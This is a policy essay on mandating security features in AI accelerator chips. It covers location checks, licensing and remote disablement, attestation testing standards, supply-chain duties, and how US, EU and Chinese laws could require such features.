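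This makes it much harder to argue that location software is impractical. But 100,000 GPUs is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and the new requirement covers the companies that are easiest to reach. A shell company that buys servers through a reseller and ships them on has no reason to install the software. Nvidia also decides which customers must use it and could drop the requirement, whereas a law would bind Nvidia and its competitors.

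### Licences and off switches

A ping can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its fast connections to other chips if it can't verify its location. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes tamper-resistant checks that every new AI chip would have to pass in order to function.

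A region lock makes the high failure rate of legitimate chips a serious problem. If half the chips in a legitimate data centre can't reply to a landmark fast enough, an official can send an email about them, but a region lock would turn them off. A lock would need a much denser network of landmarks, generous time limits, and another way for owners to prove where their chips are.

Remote disablement looks simpler, but it requires the chip to be online. The maker or a regulator sends the chip a signed command, and the chip checks the signature and then stops working. AI Frontiers notes that owners can already disable a stolen iPhone this way. A smuggler can block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, so remote disablement works best on owners who keep their chips online, which law-abiding owners are more likely to do.

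A usage licence avoids this weakness because the chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a version called offline licensing. The regulator signs a short file that names one chip and a permitted amount of use. The owner can load the file from a memory stick, so the chip needs no network connection. The chip checks the signature, counts its own use, and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out.

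An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in training, so a licence for 30 days of continuous work would allow about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Counting operations has an advantage over setting an expiry date because the chip doesn't need a tamper-proof clock, though it does need a counter that the owner can't reset. An owner who could restore an earlier count, or load older firmware that didn't check licences, could run the chip indefinitely on a single licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100's protection against reloading old firmware is probably too weak for such purposes, and that new chips could be necessary.

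Licensing is therefore much further from use than pinging. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says that delay-based location checks could start soon on existing chips, while some other mechanisms may need years of research to be secure. It recommends that BIS introduce requirements in stages. Foster wants to move faster, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

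Failures also affect different people under the two systems. If the office that sends shutdown commands goes offline for a week, some smuggled chips run for another week. If the office that issues licences goes offline, legitimate data centres start to shut down as their allowances run out. Longer licences reduce that danger but also let smuggled chips run for longer. Theft of the signing key would be an even greater risk. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences to every chip that accepted it, and the regulator would have to replace the key on all those chips, including the ones that never go online.

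## Writing a requirement that makers can meet and testers can check

A legislator who wants to require one of these features in every advanced chip has to describe it precisely enough that a chipmaker's lawyers and a testing laboratory would agree on whether a chip complies. The drafter has to define which chips are covered, choose whether to prescribe a design or a result, specify the attacker the chip must resist, specify the test, say what happens if someone breaks a chip that passed, and set the dates. The order matters because a test means little until the attacker is specified, and the drafter can't set realistic dates without knowing how long the test takes.

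### Which chips the rule covers

US export rules define advanced chips mainly by performance. Testers can measure performance, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the computing used for frontier training doubles about every six months, so a threshold that covers only the best chips today will soon cover ordinary ones. Makers can also design a chip to fall just below the threshold, and buyers can link many weaker chips together. Performance limits also cover some products unintentionally. CNAS notes that the October 2023 controls required permission to export certain consumer graphics cards.

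Measuring whole clusters instead can leave out small ones that need protection. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied reporting duties to clusters that had fast networking and exceeded 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup>, so the order would have covered a site with about 100,000 of them. The laboratory's 1,000 rented GPUs could hold a model well worth stealing, but they would have reached only about 1% of the threshold.

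A definition by function, such as "sold for use in data centres", would leave out gaming cards, but some products are hard to classify. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a confidential-computing server with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards, from a product line also used in workstations. A chip's designer also can't rely on place of use, because they have to decide on a root of trust years before anyone knows where the chip will be used.

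A practical rule could split the duties, using a chip's performance and function to decide what the maker must build in, and its place of use to decide what the operator must do. The maker's duties could cover any processor package that exceeds both a set calculation speed and a set speed of communication with other chips, with a regulator revising both thresholds every year. The thresholds would apply to the whole package because Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs join two pieces of silicon in one. The communication threshold would exempt most gaming cards, which calculate fast but communicate slowly. It would also leave a gap, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

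### A design or a result

A rule can prescribe a design, such as a separate security processor with a private key burned into fuses. The maker then knows exactly what to build, and a tester can confirm it from the chip's documents. But this rule would exclude a chip that derives its key from random differences in its silicon, which may be safer. A rule can instead prescribe a result, for example that the machine's operator must be unable to read the model's weights. Engineers can then choose their own method, but no laboratory can try everything an operator might try.

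The Chip Security Act tends to specify results rather than methods. It calls for location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). Two companies could interpret "feasible" very differently, and the wording ties the requirement to the technology available on the date of enactment.

Thiergart and colleagues offer a better pattern. They start from an existing NIST control that requires signature checks on software but leaves a blank for which software to check. They fill it in with all code that runs on the accelerators holding the weights, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations. Accompanying guidance gives examples of acceptable methods. A legislature could similarly set the required result, let a regulator fill in and update the blanks, and publish a list of designs that count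 as sufficient.

One of their examples also shows how a requirement can suit one user and not another. It restricts the accelerator to programs that someone has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. A laboratory that serves one model could do this, but a cloud company whose customers write their own programs could hardly comply.

### How strong an attacker

A tester can't check a requirement that says only "resistant to tampering". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers into commercial firms that want to avoid costs or reporting, well-funded groups outside government, and states with chip-analysis laboratories. It argues that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two and leave evidence when a state cheats, because even a state can't economically probe thousands of chips one by one. That standard suits a limit on large training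 runs better than it suits the protection of model weights, because opening one server may be enough to steal them.

The paper also predicts that commercial firms will attack mostly through software. TEE.fail had already made that doubtful, because its probe costs under $1,000, which a company with a reason to cheat can easily afford.

The drafter can avoid such labels by stating the attacker's resources. A schedule to the law might describe a person with 30 days of unsupervised access to the server, $50,000 of equipment and everything published about the design. Those numbers are a policy choice and people will dispute them, but a laboratory can use them to plan and price a test attack.

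### What existing tests examine

The best-known standard for testing this kind of hardware is FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. These are the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and a government programme run by NIST reviews their reports. The standard has four levels, which differ most in physical protection.

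| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with erasure of keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, with erasure of keys, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Nvidia's H100 holds a Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped obtain it. The certificate shows that an outside laboratory checked the chip's cryptography and that tampering with the module should leave traces. It doesn't show that the H100 is safe from an operator with a probe. The test also covers only the module, and TEE.fail attacked the CPU, which is outside it. A server made entirely of certified parts could therefore still accept a forged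 report.

Common Criteria, an international scheme, can cover a whole product. An evaluator checks the product against a list of security claims, which the maker may write itself or take from a shared "protection profile" for that type of product. The scheme's seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly the evaluator checked, so a high level attached to narrow claims can mislead a buyer. For smart cards, laboratories carry out physical attacks and score them by the time, skill and equipment they need. A mandate that relied on Common Criteria would need a protection profile for accelerators that includes resistance to physical attacks. Otherwise, makers could leave it out of their claims.

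The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme is closer to how data centres buy hardware. Since 2023, approved outside firms have used it to review devices and their firmware, starting with a threat model. Each review produces a report of the weaknesses found, with a severity score for each. NCC Group, one of the approved firms, stresses that a review has no pass or fail result. The programme's Scope 3 is the most relevant to a mandate. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes it as covering physical attacks on parts such as the root of trust and stored secrets.

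A regulator can't make a security review a condition of sale unless the review has a pass mark. The Open Compute Project partly filled that gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for particular kinds of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* presents it as the target that S.A.F.E. lacked. Disclosure is a harder problem. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* assures makers that only they can submit a report for publication, and that they may delay or withhold it. A mandate would have to require that the regulator receive every report, including unfavorable ones.

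The other schemes should copy S.A.F.E.'s signed report, which identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash. The report uses CoRIM, a machine-readable format that Nvidia also uses for reference values. A verifier could therefore check that a chip runs the same firmware that an outsider reviewed. This would answer the Trusted Computing Group's complaint that a hash means little unless someone has audited the firmware it identifies.

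### Certificates that arrive after the chip

Nvidia releases a new generation or major revision of its AI accelerators about once a year. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole FIPS 140-3 process takes 18 to 30 months and costs over $200,000. Nvidia can easily afford this, but the process takes longer than the time between releases.

The H100's history fits that range. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates, lists it as under test from 22 February 2024. Its certificate is number 5446, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026, so the H100 probably received its certificate around then, after about 29 months. By then Nvidia was selling Blackwell and preparing to ship Vera Rubin. A law that banned sales before certification would have kept the H100 off the market until it was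 nearly two generations old.

The government's share of the delay has since shrunk. ABI Research described a queue of almost two years, but NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 shows only 13 named modules waiting for review to begin, nine of them for less than five weeks. An Amazon security engine spent 377 days with NIST up to June 2026, 329 of them waiting, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs. A module named after Nvidia's Vera processor waited 22 days, though it was still under review on 6 November, according to sec-certs.

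Much of the remaining time passes before NIST receives anything. Of the 226 modules that NIST listed as under test on 28 November, two from the chipmaker Marvell had been on the list since March 2024. Makers cause some of the delay, because laboratories have to wait for their documents and corrections. NIST concedes that its reviews have struggled to keep up with faster software releases, and is working on automation (NIST, 2026).

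A mandate could fit a yearly cycle if testing focused on the part that changes least. A maker could have one root of trust certified once and reuse it in several generations of chips. Testers would then need to check only how the designer had connected it in each new chip. The law could also allow provisional sales. Similarly, NIST agreed in February 2024 to provisionally validate modules submitted before that year, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. But a maker could sell a million chips before the laboratory finds a flaw, so provisional approval makes most sense for features that the maker can repair by update.

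### Two drafts of an attestation clause

A first draft might read:

> Every covered chip shall support remote attestation based on a hardware root of trust.

The H100 already complies with this clause because it supports attestation. If the laboratory accepted TEE.fail's forged CPU report and borrowed GPU report, and sent its key to an unprotected server, the maker would still be in compliance. The draft does not require a test of whether a false report would succeed.

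A better draft is longer:

> A maker may sell a covered chip only if the chip can produce a signed report that (a) contains a number the verifier has just chosen, (b) identifies the chip, its firmware and its security settings, and (c) forms part of one statement covering every processor that handles the protected data in readable form. The maker shall publish, free of charge, the reference values and revocation notices that a verifier needs. An accredited laboratory shall test the chip with each CPU the maker approves for it. The laboratory shall try to get a false report accepted by replaying an old report, relaying one from another machine, and extracting a signing key with the resources in Schedule 1, and shall pass the chip only if every attempt fails.

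Part (a) defeats a replayed report, and part (c) defeats the borrowed GPU report as long as the CPU's key is safe. No verifier can detect the forged CPU report from the report alone, because its signature is valid. The clause has to address that attack earlier, during laboratory testing, when a tester with 30 days and $50,000 should be able to repeat TEE.fail and refuse the certificate.

Applied today, that refusal would cover Nvidia's confidential GPUs when paired with any CPU that TEE.fail defeats. The drafter could limit the schedule to remote attackers at first, require operators to guard the building, and add physical attackers once better CPUs exist. Alternatively, the drafter could require physical resistance now and accept that makers will have little to sell. The first option seems the only workable one for a general mandate, provided that the certificate clearly lists the attackers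 the laboratory left out of its evaluation.

Neither draft covers location. Nvidia's attestation establishes the state of the firmware and whether confidential mode is on, but not where the chip is (*5G CATS*, 2026). A legislature that also wants location verified has to add a requirement for it.

### From the designer to the scrapyard

A chip passes through many companies before it reaches the laboratory's rented server. If the requirement applied only to the designer, most of those companies would be free to undo the designer's work.

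| Company | What the rule should require | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Build the root of trust, sign firmware, keep certifying keys in sealed modules | A thief copies a certifying key and vouches for chips that don't exist |
| Foundry | Make the approved design and account for every piece of silicon, including rejects | Someone alters the circuit or sells rejects as good parts |
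| Memory supplier | Ship traceable parts and keep batch records | Someone substitutes altered memory |
| Packager and tester | Load or generate keys in a closed area and keep no copies | An employee copies keys or swaps a die |
| Server maker | Fit approved parts, turn debugging off, record which chips went into which server | Someone fits a probe between CPU and memory |
| Reseller | Check the buyer and pass on the ownership record | Servers go to a forbidden buyer under false labels |
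| Operator | Install updates, control access, report moves and disposals | Staff attach a probe, or a scrapped chip gives up its key |

Keys are most exposed when the factory first puts them into the chip. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, the chipmaker Infineon loads a key at its own factory, and the customer can take control of the root of trust only by obtaining a certificate online. The chip's memory is then checked for anything that shouldn't be there. Infineon also considered doing final programming in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor, but found that this would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a similar room would raise its price by a much smaller percentage.

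The requirement should also cover disposal. A security manager at Keysight, a maker of test equipment, warns in the same article that somebody could extract the identity from a decommissioned chip and use it to impersonate a different CPU or GPU. Operators should therefore report each disposal, and the designer should then revoke the chip's certificate, which does the operator no harm if the chip really is scrap.

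Shared duties are another weak point. Nvidia's template lists who must supply evidence for each layer of a confidential server, and it assigns the CPU's enclave jointly to the server maker or integrator and a "platform security owner". Engineers can divide that work between themselves, but a court would want one responsible company. The server maker is the natural choice because it sees the CPU, the GPUs and the memory together.

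Resellers are the hardest to reach. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but many small resellers spread around the world. Under US export rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what resellers do unless the companies know of a planned diversion, although they must not deliberately avoid finding out. A built-in feature helps here because it stays with the chip whoever sells it. Requirements for operators could follow the existing US rules for approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

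### When somebody breaks a certified chip

Researchers will find flaws in chips that passed, and the law should specify in advance who then has to act. It also has to define what counts as a break, because makers will always be tempted to call an attack out of scope, as Intel and AMD did with physical attacks in response to TEE.fail. If the law defines a break as any attack that an accredited laboratory can repeat with the resources in Schedule 1, makers can't exclude such an attack themselves.

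If one chip's key is stolen, the maker can revoke that chip's certificate. If the firmware has a flaw, the maker has to publish a corrected version and, after a grace period, withdraw the reference values for the old one. The chip should also reject older firmware. The loader proposed in *FAARM* does this by recording the last version it accepted and rejecting any firmware whose version number isn't higher. But an H100 reloads its firmware at every start, so under that rule it would reject its own current version. For such chips, the law should require firmware no older than the last version accepted.

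Urgent patches can conflict with certification. A FIPS certificate applies only to the versions it lists, so an operator who installs a security fix may be running firmware that nobody has validated. The rule should treat a patched version as certified while a laboratory reviews the change, so that operators don't have to keep vulnerable firmware to stay compliant.

A flaw in the silicon can't be patched, and recalling every affected chip could shut down much of the world's AI capacity. The retirement of the older FIPS 140-2 standard offers a milder model. NIST planned to move FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after 21 September 2026. US agencies could then keep using the products in existing systems but couldn't buy them for new ones, as Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* explains. Similarly, a chip with an unfixable physical flaw could stay in use in guarded buildings but no longer count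 as protected against the operator, and after a set date the maker could no longer sell it as compliant.

The maker must also report exploited flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires this, and a chip mandate could use the same deadlines.

### Updates, new boards and new silicon

The dates depend mostly on whether a feature needs a firmware update, a new circuit board or enclosure, or a new chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) is the fullest attempt to sort the possible mechanisms. It grades 20 of them as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It warns legislators against enacting rules that assume mechanisms in the last two grades already exist.

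Some of the paper's ratings are out of date. It rates the attestation of AI workloads as needing research because confidential computing on GPUs can't yet cover more than one GPU. Blackwell and Vera Rubin don't have that limit, but the rating still holds for a training run spread over hundreds of racks and for any workload whose owner is willing to attack the hardware. The paper also rates software location checks as near-term, but one such tool, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is already in use.

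| Feature | What it needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation on an H100 or later Nvidia GPU | Software and firmware | Available now |
| Delay-based location check | Firmware and landmark servers | About a year |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | New silicon, from Blackwell onwards | On sale, but older chips can't add it |
| Tamper-evident or sealed enclosure | New board or server casing, sometimes new silicon | One to four years |
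| CPU memory encryption that withstands probes | New silicon | Unknown, since research continues |
| Use limits that the owner can't remove | New silicon | 18 months to four years, then about four more to spread |

Even the top row involves more than one update. For confidential mode on a single H100, NVIDIA specifies minimum versions of the GPU's firmware, the host's kernel, the virtual machine's operating system and the verification software. An operator could update the GPU and still not meet the other minimums, so the duty to update has to cover the whole server.

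The bottom row is slow mainly because makers have to design, test and manufacture the chip, and buyers then have to replace their old ones. The size of the circuits matters little. One design for metering puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is fewer than 400 million in total, or under half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that such small blocks could resist physical attack, but even several times as many transistors would fit. If work began in January 2027, the feature would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The concentration of chipmaking in a few countries makes such a mandate enforceable, but the paper's rough guess is that this concentration will erode between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves little room for a late start.

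A single deadline would therefore be too early for the silicon or later than the firmware needs. A law passed in 2027 could require attestation and free reference data within a year, and sealed enclosures for servers sold from 2031. For features that need new silicon, the deadline should be counted from the day the regulator publishes the final specification, because designers can't build to a draft.

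### The chips already in use

All these dates apply to new chips. Suppose the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and no chips go out of use. If the total is *C* on the day every new chip must comply, it will be *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The old chips still provide *C*, so their share is 1/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

Frontier training doubles every six months, which corresponds to a *g* of 4. This is the rate for the largest training runs, which can also grow by running longer or using a larger share of existing chips, so the total stock of chips has probably grown more slowly. The table includes two lower rates for that reason.

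| Years after the rule applies | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

At any of these rates, old chips become a small part of the total within four years without any recalls. Retirement would shrink their share further, though hardware failure alone would barely change it. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 98 per cent of the chips would still work after four years. Operators are more likely to retire old chips because new ones do more work for the same electricity.

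Old chips can become a smaller share of the total without becoming less dangerous. With *g* at 3, they make up 4 per cent of the world's computing power after three years, but that 4 per cent is as much as the whole world had when the rule took effect. It could still train any model that was possible then, and more capable ones as algorithms improve. If the rule takes effect three years later, the exempt chips will have 27 times as much computing power.

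The laboratory can manage the installed base by refusing to put its weights on chips that don't comply. A regulator could require the same of anyone who handles the most valuable models, and require updates wherever an old chip can accept them. Neither measure would do much to stop a state that wants to train in secret. The table also gives a world average, but old chips won't be spread evenly. Their share stays at 100 per cent in a country that stops importing compliant chips and makes none of its own, however fast the rest of the world builds them.

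## Choosing a law that reaches the chips

An attestation clause, however well written, affects only the chips its law covers. Four cases show how far different laws reach. Nvidia sells a GPU to a data centre in Malaysia. An American company installs an identical GPU in Texas. A Chinese cloud company runs Huawei's Ascend accelerators in China. Google builds a TPU and rents it out by the hour from its own data centre, but never sells it.

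A government that wants secure chips can attach conditions to exports, set rules for products entering its market, buy only compliant equipment, license data centres, or agree with other states on a common rule.

### Conditions on exports

An American company already needs a licence from BIS, the export-control agency, to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and BIS can attach conditions to that licence. One attraction of this approach is that the Congressional Budget Office doesn't count extra licence conditions as a new mandate on business, because exporters can't assume that BIS will approve an application (cost estimate for *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

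Those conditions can include testing the chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews some chip exports to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS used to presume it would refuse these exports, but now considers them case by case if a third party in the United States has tested the chips and the seller has checked the customer. Nvidia's H200 is eligible. Congress could likewise require chips to go to a security laboratory before export.

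Export law also applies after a chip's first sale, covering shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Under the "foreign direct product rule", it covers some chips made entirely outside the United States, if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence for advanced chips meant for a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going.

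On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted elsewhere. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences. The requirement doesn't apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. So if a Malaysian company and an American cloud company install identical servers in Malaysia, BIS can attach licence conditions only to the Malaysian company's server.

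The November rule also puts pressure on chip designers through the foundries that make their chips. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show it when BIS hasn't approved the designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A security mandate could likewise require foundries to refuse to make any large accelerator that lacks an approved root of trust. It would reach designers in any country that depends on those foundries, but not Huawei's production inside China.

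### What the Chip Security Act requires

Huizenga, Foster and colleagues introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, with four Republicans and four Democrats as sponsors. The bill has since become weaker. A July 2025 draft shows the original wording next to the proposed changes (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

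| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips must comply within | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, as far as the Commerce Secretary's own recommendations go |
| Exporters report diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Left to the Secretary |
| Stronger features after a study | "Shall" become mandatory | "May" become mandatory | "May" become mandatory |

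The first version required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms, which suggests something in the chip or its firmware. The July draft changed this to "secured by" and listed several acceptable methods, some of which don't involve the chip. In the June text, the Secretary can accept regular on-site audits, regular statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips, location checks by ping, or another method that gives "significant confidence". The rules can differ by region and by company, so an operator in Malaysia might have to install ping software while a nearby American cloud company only has to sign a statement.

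Several provisions limit the law's effect on hardware. The June text doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geographical lock, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. Foundries have no duties unless they also design the chip. The definition of a covered chip leaves out CPUs and most network switches, although TEE.fail got its forged report by attacking a CPU. Most importantly for the GPU in Texas, the text doesn't direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States.

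The provision on stronger features is the closest the bill comes to a hardware mandate. Within two years the Secretary must study methods of preventing tampering, including how much they cost, how they affect performance and how much it would cost to defeat them at scale. The Secretary may then require the better ones within another two years. If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the first requirements are due by the end of 2027, and tamper protection might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. The original bill also ordered studies of how to verify a chip's workload and how to change the functions of smuggled chips, but the June text doesn't mention either.

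In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" audits let operators prepare. The objection to audits is sound, because an operator who knows the date can move servers or bring some back beforehand. A year seems reasonable for the first requirement, since Avellar and Grunewald expect a simple location check to take about that long. Rehman's point about record-keeping may matter more. The bill allows the Secretary to keep a register of every exported chip and its user but doesn't require one, although location checks depend on it.

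CBO expects the work to require ten more employees at BIS and to cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That seems very few people to write the regulations, process the licences and find unlicensed exporters. The Secretary can waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips have become plentiful.

### Its path through Congress

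The bill has moved forward as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senior senators planned to include it in the Senate version, despite opposition from the technology industry. Senate Democrats were then blocking debate on that version because of its cost and the war in Iran. A week later, the House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

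Support grew in December after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about whether the company's chips had reached China. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a compromise text of more than 4,000 pages. It would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the text contains the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on course to pass it within days. The House had not yet voted on it, and the negotiators may have changed the June wording.

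### The EU's rules for products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets conditions for selling a product in Europe, wherever its maker is based. It covers hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network, including components sold separately. It excludes some products that have their own sector rules, such as cars and medical devices, and products made exclusively for defence. An AI accelerator sold to a European data centre is therefore covered, whether it arrives as a card or inside a server.

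The regulation requires the maker to assess the product's risks and design it accordingly. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, start in a secure configuration, and protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, for instance through encryption. The maker must normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years. If attackers exploit one, the maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $200 billion could be fined up to $5 billion.

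The regulation doesn't mention attestation or enclaves. A maker could argue that its risk assessment shows they are unnecessary, or that a locked data centre is enough protection against physical attacks.

Makers can assess most products for compliance themselves, but the annexes list categories that require a stricter assessment.

| Category | Processors and security devices listed | How the maker shows compliance |
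|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anything not listed | Self-assessment |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers, application-specific chips (ASICs) and reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) "with security-related functionalities" | Self-assessment if the maker follows recognised European standards in full, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | Outside assessor or European certificate |
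| Critical | Hardware devices with security boxes, smart cards, secure elements | European certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

The lists don't name GPUs or AI accelerators. An H100 has a root of trust and secure boot, and a TPU is an application-specific chip, so either could belong to class I. But classification depends on a product's core function, which for an accelerator is arithmetic, so Nvidia could reasonably argue that its GPUs are ordinary products and assess them itself. Installing a listed component in a server doesn't move the server into the stricter category.

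These categories could discourage stronger protection. A maker that builds a tamper-resistant accelerator, or seals one in an enclosure, risks moving it into a class that an outside assessor must approve, while a competitor with an unprotected chip can certify the chip itself. The Commission could remove this disincentive by naming data-centre accelerators in an annex, which it can amend without a new law.

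The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products sold earlier. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Chips sold before that date are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies the chips.

A TPU that Google rents out probably falls outside the regulation, even in a data centre in Belgium. The duties begin when someone supplies a product for distribution or use on the European market, and Google supplies computing time. If another company supplied the finished boards to Google's European subsidiary, that transaction might trigger them. A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, comes closer to covering the TPU, because it obliges cloud and data-centre operators to manage their security risks and lets member states require them to use certified products.

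### China's own rules

China has several laws that could carry a chip mandate, although none of them asks for attestation or enclaves in AI accelerators.

China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, governs encryption that protects information other than state secrets. Some encryption products need testing or certification before sale, and some need an import licence. The import list issued in 2020 covers encrypted telephones and fax machines, cipher machines and VPN equipment, but not GPUs. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, must also assess how well their encryption works where other laws require them to use it. China has its own cryptographic algorithms, known as SM2, SM3 and SM4, and a common attestation format that didn't allow them would have little chance of being adopted there.

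Security review gives the Chinese government more discretion. Under measures in force since February 2022, operators of critical infrastructure must apply for a review before they buy equipment that could affect national security. The measures list high-performance computers and servers among this equipment. Reviewers consider the risk that a foreign government could cut off supply, as well as the risk of outside control or sabotage. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a review, and told these operators to stop buying its products. In 2025 the agency questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip.

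The third instrument is a preference for domestic chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. China could require security features in Huawei's accelerators by writing them into the specifications for the same data centres, and Huawei would have a strong reason to comply.

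The US also claims some authority over Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. The warning can frighten a company in Malaysia that does business with American banks, but a Chinese cloud company using Huawei chips at home has little to fear, and BIS can't send anyone to inspect its chips.

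### Purchasing, data-centre licences and agreements

Government purchasing is the quickest option because a government can change its own contracts without regulating anyone else. US agencies already have to use validated cryptographic modules, which is a large part of why makers seek FIPS 140 certificates. A purchasing rule can also cover chips that are rented out rather than sold, such as Google's TPUs. The Department of Energy can demand evidence from the hardware before it signs a contract to run a sensitive model on them. But a cloud company can build a separate compliant region for government work and leave the rest of its fleet unchanged.

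A data-centre licence applies to whoever runs the machines, regardless of who made the chips or whether anyone bought them. It is the most direct way to cover both the GPU in Texas and a TPU in Google's American data centres. Foster's planned bill on licences to operate advanced GPUs is a version of this approach. The drafter still has to choose a size threshold, and an operator could split one cluster between several companies to stay below it.

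The United States has tried to license foreign data centres through its export rules. In 2024 it let approved centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided the host country assured Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a larger scheme from January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced worldwide licensing for the most advanced chips. Approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, having never enforced it. The rule lasted less than two years, too short a time for a security feature that takes four years to reach the market.

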